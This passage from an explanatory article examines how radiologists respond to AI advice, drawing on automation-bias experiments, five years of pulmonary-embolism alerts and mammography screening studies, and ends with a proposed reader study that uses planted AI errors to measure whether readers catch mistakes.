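Gaube and colleagues also report that 28% of radiologists followed both pieces of wrong advice they saw and 28% rejected both. This is weak evidence for two types of doctor, because with only two pieces of advice, similar figures could arise by chance. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each piece, 25% would follow both and 25% would reject both.

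People may treat AI and human advice differently even though no effect of the label was found, because the estimates are compatible with a moderate difference. Morton, in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, describes a follow-up by Gaube's group with 223 physicians. Doctors who were not radiologists did 5.66% better when they thought the advice came from an AI, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The difference for radiologists was 3.41% and not significant. The follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, concerns the benefit of correct advice, so it doesn't show whether the AI label makes wrong advice more harmful.

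On present evidence, much of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice. If so, the experiments are less informative about attitudes to machines, but just as relevant to hospitals that use AI. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case themselves, and can then discuss it. An AI may comment on every case, including many where the doctor would not have asked for help. To show that an effect is specific to AI, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same advice at the same moment but believes it came from a person.

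### Lung scans over five years of AI use

Most reader studies are also too short for people to learn when an AI tends to fail. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied a longer period at a large American hospital system, using 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Between August 2019 and July 2022, the hospitals introduced an AI to detect these clots, and 62,915 of the scans date from after its introduction. When it detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displayed an alert with a heatmap.

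Radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in only 2% to 3% of the cases where the AI found none.

A one-day experiment in the first year would have found radiologists quite sceptical of the AI, but the same experiment a year later would have found them much more willing to agree with it. The values of *R* and *W* from a single session are therefore unreliable for predicting how a team will perform after years of use.

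The researchers offer three possible explanations for the fall. Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, they may have come to rely on it too much, or the hospitals may have encouraged them to agree with it to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. The rates of agreement can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody independently established which patients had clots.

Two hypothetical hospitals each receive 100 AI alerts a year. In the first, 12 alerts are wrong. Radiologists begin by rejecting all 12 and 18 right ones, and a year later they reject only the 12 wrong ones. In the second, 30 alerts are wrong. Radiologists begin by rejecting only those 30, and a year later they reject only 12 of them. Rejections fall from 30% to 12% of alerts in both hospitals. Radiologists in the first have learned to use the AI perfectly, while in the second, 18 more patients a year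 receive a false diagnosis.

The hospital data provide some evidence about who was right, but not enough to settle the question. Death rates were roughly the same before and after the AI arrived. That comparison does not isolate the change between the first and second years. The patients had also changed, with the share of scans from emergency departments rising from 56% to 75%.

Second scans are not a much better test. When a patient had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting an alert, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second scan in 31% of cases and both found none in 65%. These percentages fit a group of only 26 patients. A clear second scan also doesn't show that the first alert was wrong, because clots can dissolve. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one on the second only 36% of the time.

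Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's alerts and others almost none, which suggests that some relied on it too much or too little. But part of this spread is probably chance. A typical radiologist read about five of these scans a month, and the AI flagged about one in ten, so they saw only six or seven alerts a year. If every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting an alert, around four in ten would still reject none in a year.

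Radiologists diagnosed clots in about 1,000 scans that the AI had not flagged, roughly 15% of all the clots they reported with AI in use. This result is more reassuring than the laboratory experiments on missed findings, because the radiologists evidently did not always stop looking when there was no alert. The alert almost always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, whereas readers in most experiments see the AI's output from the start. But nobody knows how many clots both the radiologists and the AI missed, or whether radiologists would have found more without the AI.

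### A study that measures synergy and error-catching

A single study could answer whether the team beats the AI and whether people catch its mistakes. It would need four sets of results:

- **Unaided readers**, to measure what people can do and which cases they find difficult.
- **AI alone on representative cases**, to measure its real accuracy and collect its real mistakes.
- **Readers with the AI's native output**, to measure uplift and synergy.
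- **Readers with planted errors modelled on known failures**, to measure how well they catch mistakes.

Researchers should test the AI alone first, because it can process many more cases than people can. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a large study of Google's mammography system, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. But when the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, the new images were different enough that the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold. Researchers should therefore check a baseline from old cases against recent cases from the hospital that will use the AI.

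Human readers do not have to judge every case. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used records from 50,000 representative women, but its 22 readers judged only the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration, where further readers decide whether to recall the woman. Replacing the second reader with AI was non-inferior for both sensitivity and specificity. The arbitrators corrected some of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers were found later. The researchers could distinguish these two kinds of disagreement because the women had long-term follow-up. This was not possible in the study of lung clots.

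For the reading experiment, the researchers could draw extra cases with disease, record what share of each type of case they selected, and then weight the results back to ordinary frequencies. Weighting can't undo changes in readers' behaviour, such as the readiness to recall women that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues observed, so the set should not contain much more disease than necessary. Half of the readers should start without AI and half with it.

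The planted errors should copy the location, score and explanation of mistakes the AI has actually made. Suppose 40 readers each judge 200 cases with AI, and the AI is naturally wrong on ten of them. If the researchers plant ten more errors for each reader, the share of cases with wrong output rises from 5% to 10%, which is still lower than in any experiment in the table. That gives 400 readings with planted errors. If the researchers spread these over 100 cases, with four readers seeing the planted error on each and the others seeing the AI's unaltered output, the result would depend much less on a few unusual images.

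The researchers should leave the readings with planted errors out of the comparison with AI alone, because the AI did not make those errors. They can apply the formula separately to patients with and without disease, taking the AI's error rates from the representative cases and readers' responses from the experiment. They can then check the planted errors against the ten natural errors per reader. If readers do much worse on planted errors than on natural ones of the same type and difficulty, the planted errors are misleading in some way that the AI's real mistakes are not, and the researchers should not use them to predict performance in practice.

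Warning readers that some output may be altered is more honest, but it could make them unusually vigilant. The researchers could give the warning to a random half of the readers and measure its effect. Repeating the experiment with new cases after a year of ordinary use would show whether readers had become better at telling right output from wrong or just more willing to agree with the AI.
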